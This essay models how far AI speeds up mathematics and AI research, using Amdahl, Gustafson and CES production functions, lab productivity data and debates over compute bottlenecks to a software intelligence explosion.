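The closest real case so far is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A group of about 10,000 AI agents reached the proof 88 hours after the first ones started.

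If all 10,000 had worked throughout, they would have put in a century of agent time. A single agent would have had to run 10,000 times faster to match them in 88 hours. Each agent ran at a fairly ordinary speed. The group wrote about 130 billion tokens, or around 40 tokens a second for each agent, perhaps twice that if many joined late. Er's fastest figure for a leading model was 750 tokens a second.

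So the result depended heavily on both the number of copies and their ability, since the agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Without a similar run on an older model, it's hard to tell which mattered more. OpenAI also gave the Navier–Stokes agents a proof to start from, which settled a similar question about the Euler equations for fluids without friction. Nearly 100 agents had earlier taken about 50 hours to produce that proof. Staff also assigned opposite versions of the problem to different groups, and used OpenAI's coding tool to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on.

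We also can't calculate a speedup by dividing 90 years by 88 hours, which would give about 9,000. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown by 2023 that the Euler equations can produce infinite speeds under an outside force that isn't smooth. The main step left was to show this for a smooth force, and nobody knows how long that would have taken people.

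Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimates that the computing cost several million dollars. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calculates that all the project's tokens, including those used on other problems, would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Most mathematical questions will not attract that much money, so for now the supply of fast mathematical thought is itself limited.

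### Checking and understanding the proofs

Someone has to check a new proof, and other mathematicians have to understand it before they can build on it. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra translate the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and this took another 17 hours. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours, or more than 60 working years, to translate the 166-page paper. Cook calls this a ten-thousandfold fall in cost. The gain in speed is smaller, because a team could share the 132,800 working hours, while the 17 hours are elapsed time.

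Computers can also check very large proofs quickly. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers. He had made the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's model Claude. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the checks. All 175,187 files passed the same day, and one independent checking program finished in 28 minutes. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day.

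A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended. Experts had already done this for the Riemann hypothesis, because its statement was in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The statement of a new or unusual theorem would need its own check. Checking is also slower for proofs without a Lean version. The mathematician Terence Tao recalls that an early challenge called First Proof produced more plausible solutions than experts or automated tools could readily verify or digest.

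Understanding the proof is much slower. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge published no explanation in ordinary language, that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge thinks most of it is probably unnecessary. A mathematician reading ten pages a day would need about 16 years to finish it. Tao, in *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, had warned of problems with solutions that no human understands well enough to give a talk on. The field might then make no progress, because nobody could use the proof.

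The slow part of the job may even have grown, whereas Amdahl's law assumes it stays the same. Suppose people would have needed ten years to prove a theorem and one more year to absorb the proof. If a machine found the proof instantly and people still needed a year to absorb it, the speedup would be 11. But if the machine's proof took 16 years to absorb, people would understand the theorem five years later than if they had proved it themselves, although they would know much sooner that it was true.

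Whether that counts as a loss depends on what mathematics is for. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to give people insight, so the AI proofs aren't proofs. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding" rather than theorems by themselves. But someone who only needs to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true got the answer within a day. The mathematician Daniel Litt is more cheerful in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. He says that mathematicians given a library of every possible proof would be thrilled and would start reading.

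Reading is limited by the speed of thought, so a mathematician at k = 1,000 who read at the same subjective pace would finish the 60,000 pages in six days. In Greenblatt's population, where readers are as fast as authors, most of the delay would disappear, but people thinking at normal speed would still need years to follow the explanation.

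## Eight times as much code at Anthropic: a worker who can reallocate time

Between April and June 2026, the average person writing code at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared programs as in 2021–2024. By then, AI was writing almost all of the code. In July, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI-testing nonprofit METR, published a note estimating how much more research each person was getting done.

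The overall gain is probably less than eightfold, because researchers also plan experiments, interpret results and talk to colleagues. Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, while everything else took as long as before. Amdahl's law then gives a gain of 1.8, and Gustafson's law gives 4.5. Amdahl's law fixes the proportions of coding and other work the researcher does, and Gustafson's law fixes how they divide their time, but the researcher could change either. Someone whose coding gets faster might code for an hour less each day and think for an hour longer, or try out far more ideas in code and think less about each one. The CES production function covers both choices by adding one parameter.

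### A day divided between coding and other work

A production function is a formula for how much output comes from given amounts of each input. In this case the inputs are code, c, and all other work, r. We measure each as a multiple of what the researcher did before the speedup, so both start at 1. If β is the share of time that coding took before the speedup, the CES function is

Output = [β c^ρ + (1 − β) r^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

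Output also starts at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more code makes up for less of the other work. Kwa's example of perfect complements is left and right shoes, which have a σ of 0 because extra left shoes are useless without right ones. Butter and margarine can replace each other, so their σ is high. For a researcher with β = 0.5, eight times as much code with no more of anything else would leave output unchanged at σ = 0, but multiply it by 1.8 at σ = 0.5 and by 3.7 at σ = 2.

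The researcher's day has a fixed length, so more time for coding means less for other work. Let coding become g times faster while other work stays at its old speed. If the researcher now codes for a share t of the day, then

c = gt/β and r = (1 − t)/(1 − β)

It pays to move time into coding for as long as an extra hour there adds more than the same hour would add elsewhere. At the best division of the day the two gains are equal, which happens when

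t/(1 − t) = [β/(1 − β)] × g^(σ−1)

When coding gets faster, the researcher spends more time coding if σ is above 1, and less time coding and more on other work if σ is below 1. If σ is exactly 1, the division of time stays the same. In every case, the ratio of code to other work produced rises by a factor of g^σ.

Putting the best t back into the CES function gives the researcher uplift, U, the factor by which one researcher's useful output rises:

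U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

### Amdahl, Gustafson and Cobb–Douglas from one formula

With σ = 0, both exponents become −1, and the formula turns into

U = 1 / [(1 − β) + β/g]

This is Amdahl's law, with 1 − β as the share of work that doesn't speed up. The researcher needs code and other work in fixed proportions, so they can only complete the same mixture faster and start on the next one.

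When σ = 2, both exponents equal 1, so U = βg + (1 − β), the same sum as in Gustafson's law.

With σ = 1, the outer exponent would be 1/0, so we have to see what happens as σ gets close to 1. If σ − 1 is a tiny number ε, then g^ε is very nearly 1 + ε ln g, and the bracket is very nearly 1 + εβ ln g. Raising that to the power 1/ε gives e^(β ln g), or

U = g^β

Economists call this case the Cobb–Douglas function, and they use it more than any other production function.

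We now return to the project with 60 days of thinking and 40 days of waiting for experiments. The speed multiplier k replaces g, and β is 0.6. The table shows a mind's output in 100 days relative to a human's, if the mind can trade days of thinking for days of experiments.

| σ | Share of time spent thinking at k = 30 | Output at k = 30 | Output at k = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 5% | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
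| 0.5 | 21% | 3.9 | 5.7 | 6.25 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 60% | 7.7 | 63 | none |
| 2 (same sum as Gustafson's law) | 98% | 18.4 | 600 | none |

For any σ below 1, there is a ceiling of 2.5^(1/(1 − σ)). The ceiling isn't always useful. At σ = 0.9, it is about 9,500, but a mind at k = 1,000 would reach only 35.

The last row gives the same number as Gustafson's law but describes a different way of working. Gustafson's researcher still spends 40 of the 100 days on experiments. At σ = 2, the best plan is to spend 98 days thinking and two on experiments, which means 49 times as much thought as a human and about a twentieth of the experiments. If the mind kept to 60 days of thinking and 40 of experiments, the result at σ = 2 would be 13.6. Probably few laboratory projects could survive losing nearly all their experiments, so it is hard to justify 18.4 for them this way. A σ of 2 is easier to believe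 when the two inputs are, say, thinking through a design and testing it in a simulation.

### From eight times the code to an estimate of uplift

Nobody outside Anthropic knows σ for its researchers, or how much faster coding has become for them. The published figure is for the amount of code, M = 8. That is different from g, because people may now spend more or less of their day coding. The amount of code rises by g times the change in coding time, and from the best division of the day this works out as

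M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

For each value of σ, only one coding speedup fits M = 8, and that speedup determines the uplift. Kwa assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI, roughly the median guess of the people he asked, and that AI doesn't speed up the other half.

| σ | Coding speedup that fits (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
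| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2, although researchers would divide their time very differently. At σ = 0.5, extra code is worth little by itself, so people would write eight times as much only if coding had become enormously faster. They would then spend just 17% of their time on it and could do two thirds more of everything else. At σ = 2, extra code is worth a lot, so people would spend most of the day on it. Coding can't have become much more than five times faster, or they would have written more than eight times as much. A large coding speedup when extra code is worth little therefore gives about the same uplift as a smaller speedup when it is worth a lot.

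The two effects balance this well only because M happens to be close to 7.4. Near σ = 1, raising σ by a small amount Δ changes ln U by

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × Δ

The bracket is zero when ln M = 2, or M ≈ 7.4, and is only 0.08 at M = 8. If code output reached 30 times its old level, the same method would give an uplift of 3.5 at σ = 0.5 and 8.5 at σ = 2, so the code count would no longer give a good estimate of the uplift unless σ were known. Kwa still prefers the amount of code to the speed of coding as evidence, because how people divide their time reflects what extra code is worth to them.

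The estimate is more sensitive to β. With the Cobb–Douglas function, eight times the code means an uplift of 2 if coding used to take a third of researchers' time, and 4 if it took two thirds. Kwa considers β quite uncertain and says a fuller analysis should vary it.

If coding and other work were perfect complements (σ = 0), even instant coding could at most double the amount of code. The researcher would have the whole day for other work, twice as much time as before, and would need only twice the code to go with it. An eightfold increase therefore rules out σ = 0, as long as people write only code they need. Kwa thinks that coding has become less than 23 times faster and that people at Anthropic still spend more than 17% of their time on it, which would put σ at 0.5 or higher. Anthropic could narrow this down by publishing how its staff divide their time. If coding still takes about half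 of it, σ is close to 1.

Conversely, someone who is sure that coding and other work are strict complements could conclude that at least three quarters of the new code was useless. Which conclusion is right depends on whether people at Anthropic spend their time where it does the most good, and the code count doesn't show whether they do.

### Wordy code, spare code and time badly spent

Kwa's simple model also treats all code as equal, although AI probably helps more with a throwaway plotting script than with the program that controls a large training run. In a second version, Kwa splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts, treats them as complements with σ = 0.5, and sets the high-stakes speedup to the cube root of the low-stakes speedup. If coding time was originally split evenly between the two, eight times as much code would mean that low-stakes coding became 23 times faster and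 high-stakes coding 2.8 times faster, for an uplift of 2.5. Varying the low-stakes share from 30% to 90% gives uplifts of 2.3 to 2.7.

A more serious problem is that AI may use more lines to do the same job. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which open-source developers could use AI on some tasks and not on others. Ten of them completed tasks of both kinds, and their code was between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. Dividing eight by the middle estimate, 1.83, gives 4.4 times as much code, measured at the length developers would have written without AI. In the model with two kinds of code, this brings the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1.

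Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two. Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times that old level over the next two quarters. The newer models don't seem much wordier than the older ones, so most of that rise must have another cause. But if AI writes code faster than people can read it, the code may grow longer than it needs to be without anyone noticing.

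People also use AI to write programs that they would never have bothered to write by hand. At METR, these include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete reworking of a project's statistics to check a single result. The CES function accounts for some of this, because at a low σ each extra piece of code is worth less than the one before. If people choose sensibly, a program that takes one hour with AI and would have taken 25 by hand must also be worth at least an hour of the researcher's time, so each of those 25 hours of coding is worth at least a twenty-fifth of an ordinary hour.

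People don't always spend their time sensibly, though. In METR's trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with the tools explains part of that mistake, and Anthropic's staff have plenty of experience. Still, writing code with AI can be more fun than thinking about a hard problem, so people may do too much of it. This problem is hard to quantify because the model uses the time people spend on code to estimate the code's value.

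The objections are stronger together than separately. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of what remained might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code. With β = 0.5, the uplift would be the square root of 2.5, or about 1.6. Rush also doubted that any single measure could show what was happening. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, and he thinks one or more of these problems would need to have very large effects to bring it below 2.

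Anthropic's eightfold figure is an average over everyone who had contributed code in the previous 12 months. If many salespeople had started coding, they would probably have pulled the average down, which would make eight an underestimate for researchers. But much of the new code could also be for products, which earn money without making research faster.

The assumption that other work keeps its old speed could be wrong in either direction. If AI made that work 1.3 times faster, the Cobb–Douglas estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. OpenAI's September report contains some evidence that AI does speed up other work. Several teams at OpenAI that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

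AI can also create extra work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms through records of their coding, task lists and calendars, and compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity more than they raised the firms' software output. After firms adopted agents, reviews of new code took longer and more changes needed revision. If this made a researcher's other work 20% slower, Kwa's 2.8 would fall to 2.6. Most of these firms are presumably unlike an AI company, but the result is direct evidence that human review can limit the gains from faster coding.

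### From one researcher to the whole company

Anthropic's own estimates seem to conflict with an uplift of 2.5. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, described AI's effect on the company's overall pace of progress as "well short of" a doubling. But in a staff survey from March, the median respondent reported a fourfold gain in their own output.

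Kwa reconciles the uplift of 2.5 with the system card by separating one researcher's output from the company's progress. The overall research speedup also depends on computing power, which coding agents do not increase. To combine the two, Kwa borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

Research speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

This is the Cobb–Douglas function again, with labour and computing power as the inputs. If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and an uplift of about 3.5 would double its speed.

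A speedup of 1.77 isn't very far short of 2. Greenblatt's own calculation, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, has one more step and fits the system card better. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and a third to bigger training runs. Faster researchers speed up only the first part, so

Overall progress = 2/3 × (researcher uplift)^0.55 + 1/3

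| Researcher uplift | Progress in algorithms | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess) | 1.3 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast |
| 2.83 (Kwa's simple model) | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 (Anthropic's survey) | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The exponents are rough guesses. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, and over that range an uplift of 4 makes overall progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast. The system card's "well short of" a doubling is therefore compatible with most of the proposed uplifts and is little help in choosing among them.

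The survey's answer of four is harder to accept, partly because nobody outside the company knows exactly what the question meant. Greenblatt takes it to mean how much faster employees would have to work without AI to be as useful as they are with AI at normal speed. On that reading, an answer of four means that AI helps as much as having every employee do everything four times faster, including meetings, which is k = 4. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was already that useful and guessed 1.55, with low confidence.

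Employees may have answered a different question, such as how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. Redwood Research's essay lists this as a separate measure that gives higher numbers. In the first quarter of 2026, code output was 5.8 times its old level. With σ = 1 and half of the day spent on coding, redoing a week's work by hand would have taken 0.5 × 5.8 + 0.5 = 3.4 weeks, while the uplift was only 2.4. The 3.4 is Gustafson's sum, which counts every extra program at the full time needed to write it by hand, including programs that nobody would have written that way. Employees could therefore have honestly answered four even if their uplift was well below four.

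Surveys like this have other weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and the way it framed them.

Anthropic also estimated that doubling overall progress would require roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing. If it meant an uplift of 40 rather than four, its model differs greatly from Greenblatt's. With two thirds of progress coming from algorithms, an uplift of 40 would double the overall pace if the exponent on labour were about 0.25. That is below Greenblatt's range and would mean that research depends mostly on computing power. But Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30 times, so the comparison is weak.

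### Later measurements at three companies

Anthropic's description of its speedup changed within a few months. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

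METR then studied the company from inside for eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

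This estimate relies partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies gives 1.4. The index covers well-specified tasks, and progress on them may not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

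METR's figure isn't a measure of uplift, because a company can also improve its models faster by buying more chips or hiring more people. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, AI alone would then have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. The simple formula Kwa uses turns this into a researcher uplift of 2.9, close to the estimate from the code count. Greenblatt's longer formula gives 4.2. METR's result supports the view that AI was already speeding up research considerably, but whether it agrees with Kwa's estimate depends on how much of the progress came from algorithms.

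Anthropic also measures how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude produced some of the ratings behind the 26% figure. If that 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of 1.35. The true speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead and people can move their time to wherever it is most useful.

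OpenAI has published more detail about what its agents do. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson found that its researchers' use of coding agents, priced at what outside customers would pay, has recently been doubling about every month. The median researcher used more than $600 worth a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. But spending is an input, and research output is unlikely to have quadrupled in two months.

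OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, also measures results, and The Rundown AI gives the main ones. Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the rise may come from choosing more suitable ones, which would itself be a case of people reallocating work as their tools improve.

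The gains were very uneven. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). High-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents wrote in August. OpenAI's interviewees complained about agents' research judgment and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said the company's coding tool had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Kwa's assumption that AI speeds up only coding may therefore become less accurate with each new model.

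OpenAI's closest equivalent to a measure of uplift comes from a survey of 101 people. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, the agents multiply the value of each person by about 1.7. That figure measures extra colleagues rather than faster ones, so the equivalent speed multiplier would be somewhat lower. The question was hypothetical, but the answer is much closer to Greenblatt's 1.55 than to the 4 from Anthropic's survey.

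In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to design, train and debug its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and had contributed to its faster release schedule (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). We can't infer from faster releases how much faster the research has become, because a lab can also release models more often by improving each one less.

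The gain from faster coding also depends on how much of a lab's work is coding. Suppose coding made up only 10% of the work that improves a lab's models, and more code couldn't replace any of the rest. Amdahl's law would then give a speedup of at most 1.11, which would be hard to see in benchmark scores or release dates. If Kavukcuoglu is right that the effect is large, then probably either coding was a much bigger share of the lab's work or AI now also helps with other parts.

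## Researchers and computing power at AI companies: a fixed outside input

A researcher whose coding gets faster can spend less of the day on code and more on everything else, because both come out of the same working hours. But experiments also need computing power, which more thinking can't supply. To find out whether a new training method works, an AI company has to train a model with it, which takes a certain number of chip-hours. The company can buy more chips over a few years, but for the next few weeks it has to use the ones it has.

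A fixed supply of chips limits a fast mind more than the laboratory in the 100-day project does. The laboratory is idle for the 60 days the researcher spends thinking. A mind that needs only minutes to think can start the next project's experiments 60 days earlier and run 2.5 times as many a year. If a company's chips already run day and night, they have no idle time to fill, so faster thinking helps only if it improves the experiments or makes some of them unnecessary.

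### The ceiling when thought grows without limit

The CES function works here too, with thought and computing power as the two inputs. Suppose that thought grows to L times its old amount, through faster minds or more copies, while computing power stays at 1. If thought has a weight of β, then

Speedup = [β L^ρ + (1 − β)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The speedup here is how many times faster the company improves its algorithms. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. Only the term for computing power remains, and the speedup approaches

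Ceiling = (1 − β)^(1/ρ) = [1/(1 − β)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

With equal weights, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). Tom Davidson calculates several of these ceilings in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using ρ instead of σ, where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

| σ | ρ | Speedup with 30 times the thought | Speedup with 1,000 times the thought | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
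| 0.5 | −1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 4.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 4.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.5 | 32 | none |

A researcher who can reallocate time has a higher ceiling, by a factor of 1/(1 − β). With equal weights that factor is two, because instant coding would double the time for other work. A company can't turn its researchers' spare hours into chips, so if thought and computing power were perfect complements (σ = 0), unlimited thought would gain it nothing, whereas Amdahl's law would still give a speedup of two.

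The ceiling matters less at k = 30 than at k = 1,000. For σ from 0.71 to 1, 30 times the thought gives a speedup of 3.2 to 5.5, while 1,000 times the thought gives a speedup of 4.9 to 32.

The weights also change the ceiling a lot, though Davidson treats them as less important than ρ. If a company spends its money well, each input's weight should equal its share of the cost. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. At σ = 0.83, setting β to 1/3 lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6, while using Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55 raises it to 54.

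### Epoch AI's argument from manufacturing

Davidson was replying to *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The essay argues against a software intelligence explosion. In such an explosion, AI systems would improve the algorithms that AI runs on, so the company could run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers would improve the algorithms further. Epoch AI objects that research also needs data from experiments, so the acceleration would last only until the company ran short of computing power for them.

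Epoch AI notes that AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental computing power and the fastest software progress among various software fields. Both rates are currently around three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that computing power matters, but it doesn't show whether thought could replace it.

Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it used the economists Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing. It concluded that a software intelligence explosion would stall before efficiency improved tenfold. Epoch AI didn't show its calculation, but Davidson's reconstruction gives a ceiling of about sixfold. More recent figures don't strengthen the case for an explosion. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of AI in developing economies, cites a 2021 estimate by the same two economists of 0.5 to 0.7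 for the United States. With equal weights, that range gives ceilings between twofold and fivefold.

But a ceiling of six limits only the pace of progress, and six times the recent pace would be very fast. If efficiency normally triples in a year, six years' progress in one year would multiply it by 729. The total improvement would stay below tenfold only if new ideas became harder to find so quickly that the pace soon fell again.

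Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the general condition. They write the speed at which algorithms improve as

Rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms so far, and F is research effort, which comes from the CES function. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects the next step, λ allows for duplicated work, and θ is a constant. If σ is below 1, F can't pass its ceiling however many AI researchers the company runs. Growth can then become explosive only if φ is greater than 1, in which case human researchers would eventually have made growth explosive without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. If σ is 1 or more, F can keep growing as better algorithms supply more AI researchers, and growth can become explosive at a much lower φ.

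Epoch AI also points out that software libraries and AI coding tools had already automated much of the programming in research without causing an explosion of progress. It admits that all this evidence is low-quality and can't rule out a σ of 1 or more in AI research.

### How well the factory estimates carry over

Davidson points out that in the data behind such estimates, the ratio of labour to capital often varies by only about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would multiply the amount of thought many thousands of times. In a CES function with equal weights, doubling the amount of thought gives a speedup of 1.33 at σ = 0.5, 1.38 at σ = 0.71 and 1.41 at σ = 1, so a small error in measuring output could hide the difference. The value of σ might also change over such a huge range. It could be lower at the far end as well as higher, so this objection adds uncertainty without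 making a high ceiling much more likely.

The factory estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers, whereas AI researchers could become cleverer and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. This suggests that quality matters a great deal, but a mind that is only faster doesn't get that benefit. It doesn't have to divide up a train of thought, as copies must, so it may be better than extra workers at making do with few experiments, though we can't work out how much better from the factory estimates.

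Davidson also replies that computing power is only a means of running experiments, and experiments can be made to need less of it. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The chips can also run twice as many AI researchers. Doubling both inputs of a CES function doubles its output at any σ, so the ceiling rises as algorithms become more efficient.

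A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs are informative, and that the number of these stays fixed. Davidson doubts this, because over the previous ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer experiments near that size, yet progress in algorithms didn't slow down. This evidence is weakened by the fact that AI companies were also hiring rapidly, and progress might have slowed if they hadn't.

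Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* treats whether researchers can learn what they need from small models as a crux of the debate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few innovations that have a greater effect at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms for the main stage of training improve by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier. If that is right, researchers confined to small experiments would underestimate some of the best ideas and might discard them.

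Davidson also argues that the ceilings from the factory estimates are too low. Given unlimited thought, a company could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of its software. A washing-machine factory would gain much less. After talking to AI researchers, Davidson finds a ceiling below ten implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, and so thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. This argument depends on guesses about the ceiling, and nobody has seen what unlimited thought could do. Davidson accepts that a sceptic could believe the ceiling is low.

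The CES function with σ below 1 also assumes that the weakest input limits research. Davidson suggests that there may be several routes to better AI, and that a company needs only one that uses little computing power. It could, for example, improve the software around a model or use the model to generate better training data. This helps only if at least one such route yields enough progress before reaching its own bottleneck.

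In principle, thought could replace chips, because enough minds could do an experiment's arithmetic themselves. A mind at k = 1,000 that did one multiplication per subjective second would do 1,000 per real second. A leading AI chip does about a million billion per second, so replacing it would take a trillion such minds, and those minds would presumably need chips to run on. The ceiling therefore can't be strictly correct for unlimited thought, but replacing chips this way has no practical use.

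Davidson also replies that σ is hard to measure in any industry and that fast minds would reorganise research quickly. He defines a software intelligence explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (which counts better algorithms as extra computing power) in under a year without new hardware. He gives this a 10–40% chance of happening despite the limits on computing power.

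### What four companies spent on people and chips

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research directly, using the staff, wages and computing power of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If chips become cheaper relative to researchers, a company that wants the most research for its money will use more computing power per employee. How much more depends on σ:

ln(computing power per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of computing power) + constant

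When computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, the company should use about three times as much of it per employee if σ = 0.5, ten times as much if σ = 1, and 100 times as much if σ = 2. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the companies' actual choices, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year, and got 2.58. That would make thought and computing power strong substitutes, so a fixed supply of computing power would not put a ceiling on output.

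They then replaced computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, because a company with larger models may need larger experiments. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make thought and experiments perfect complements.

The same data can give both answers because computing power became much cheaper while the largest training runs grew even faster, so a single near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Meanwhile, the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power. Spending a larger share on an input suggests that it is replacing something else if it is getting cheaper, but that the companies can't do without it if it is getting more expensive.

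Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using 100 times as much of it per employee. σ is then 2 if the input is measured as computing power. But if the largest training runs have also become 1,000 times bigger, each near-frontier experiment costs 100 times as much as before relative to wages, and the company can run only a tenth as many per employee, so σ is 0.5 if the input is measured as experiments.

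Whitfill and Wu don't settle which version is right. The version that uses plain computing power has somewhat better data. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, and doing so changed it completely.

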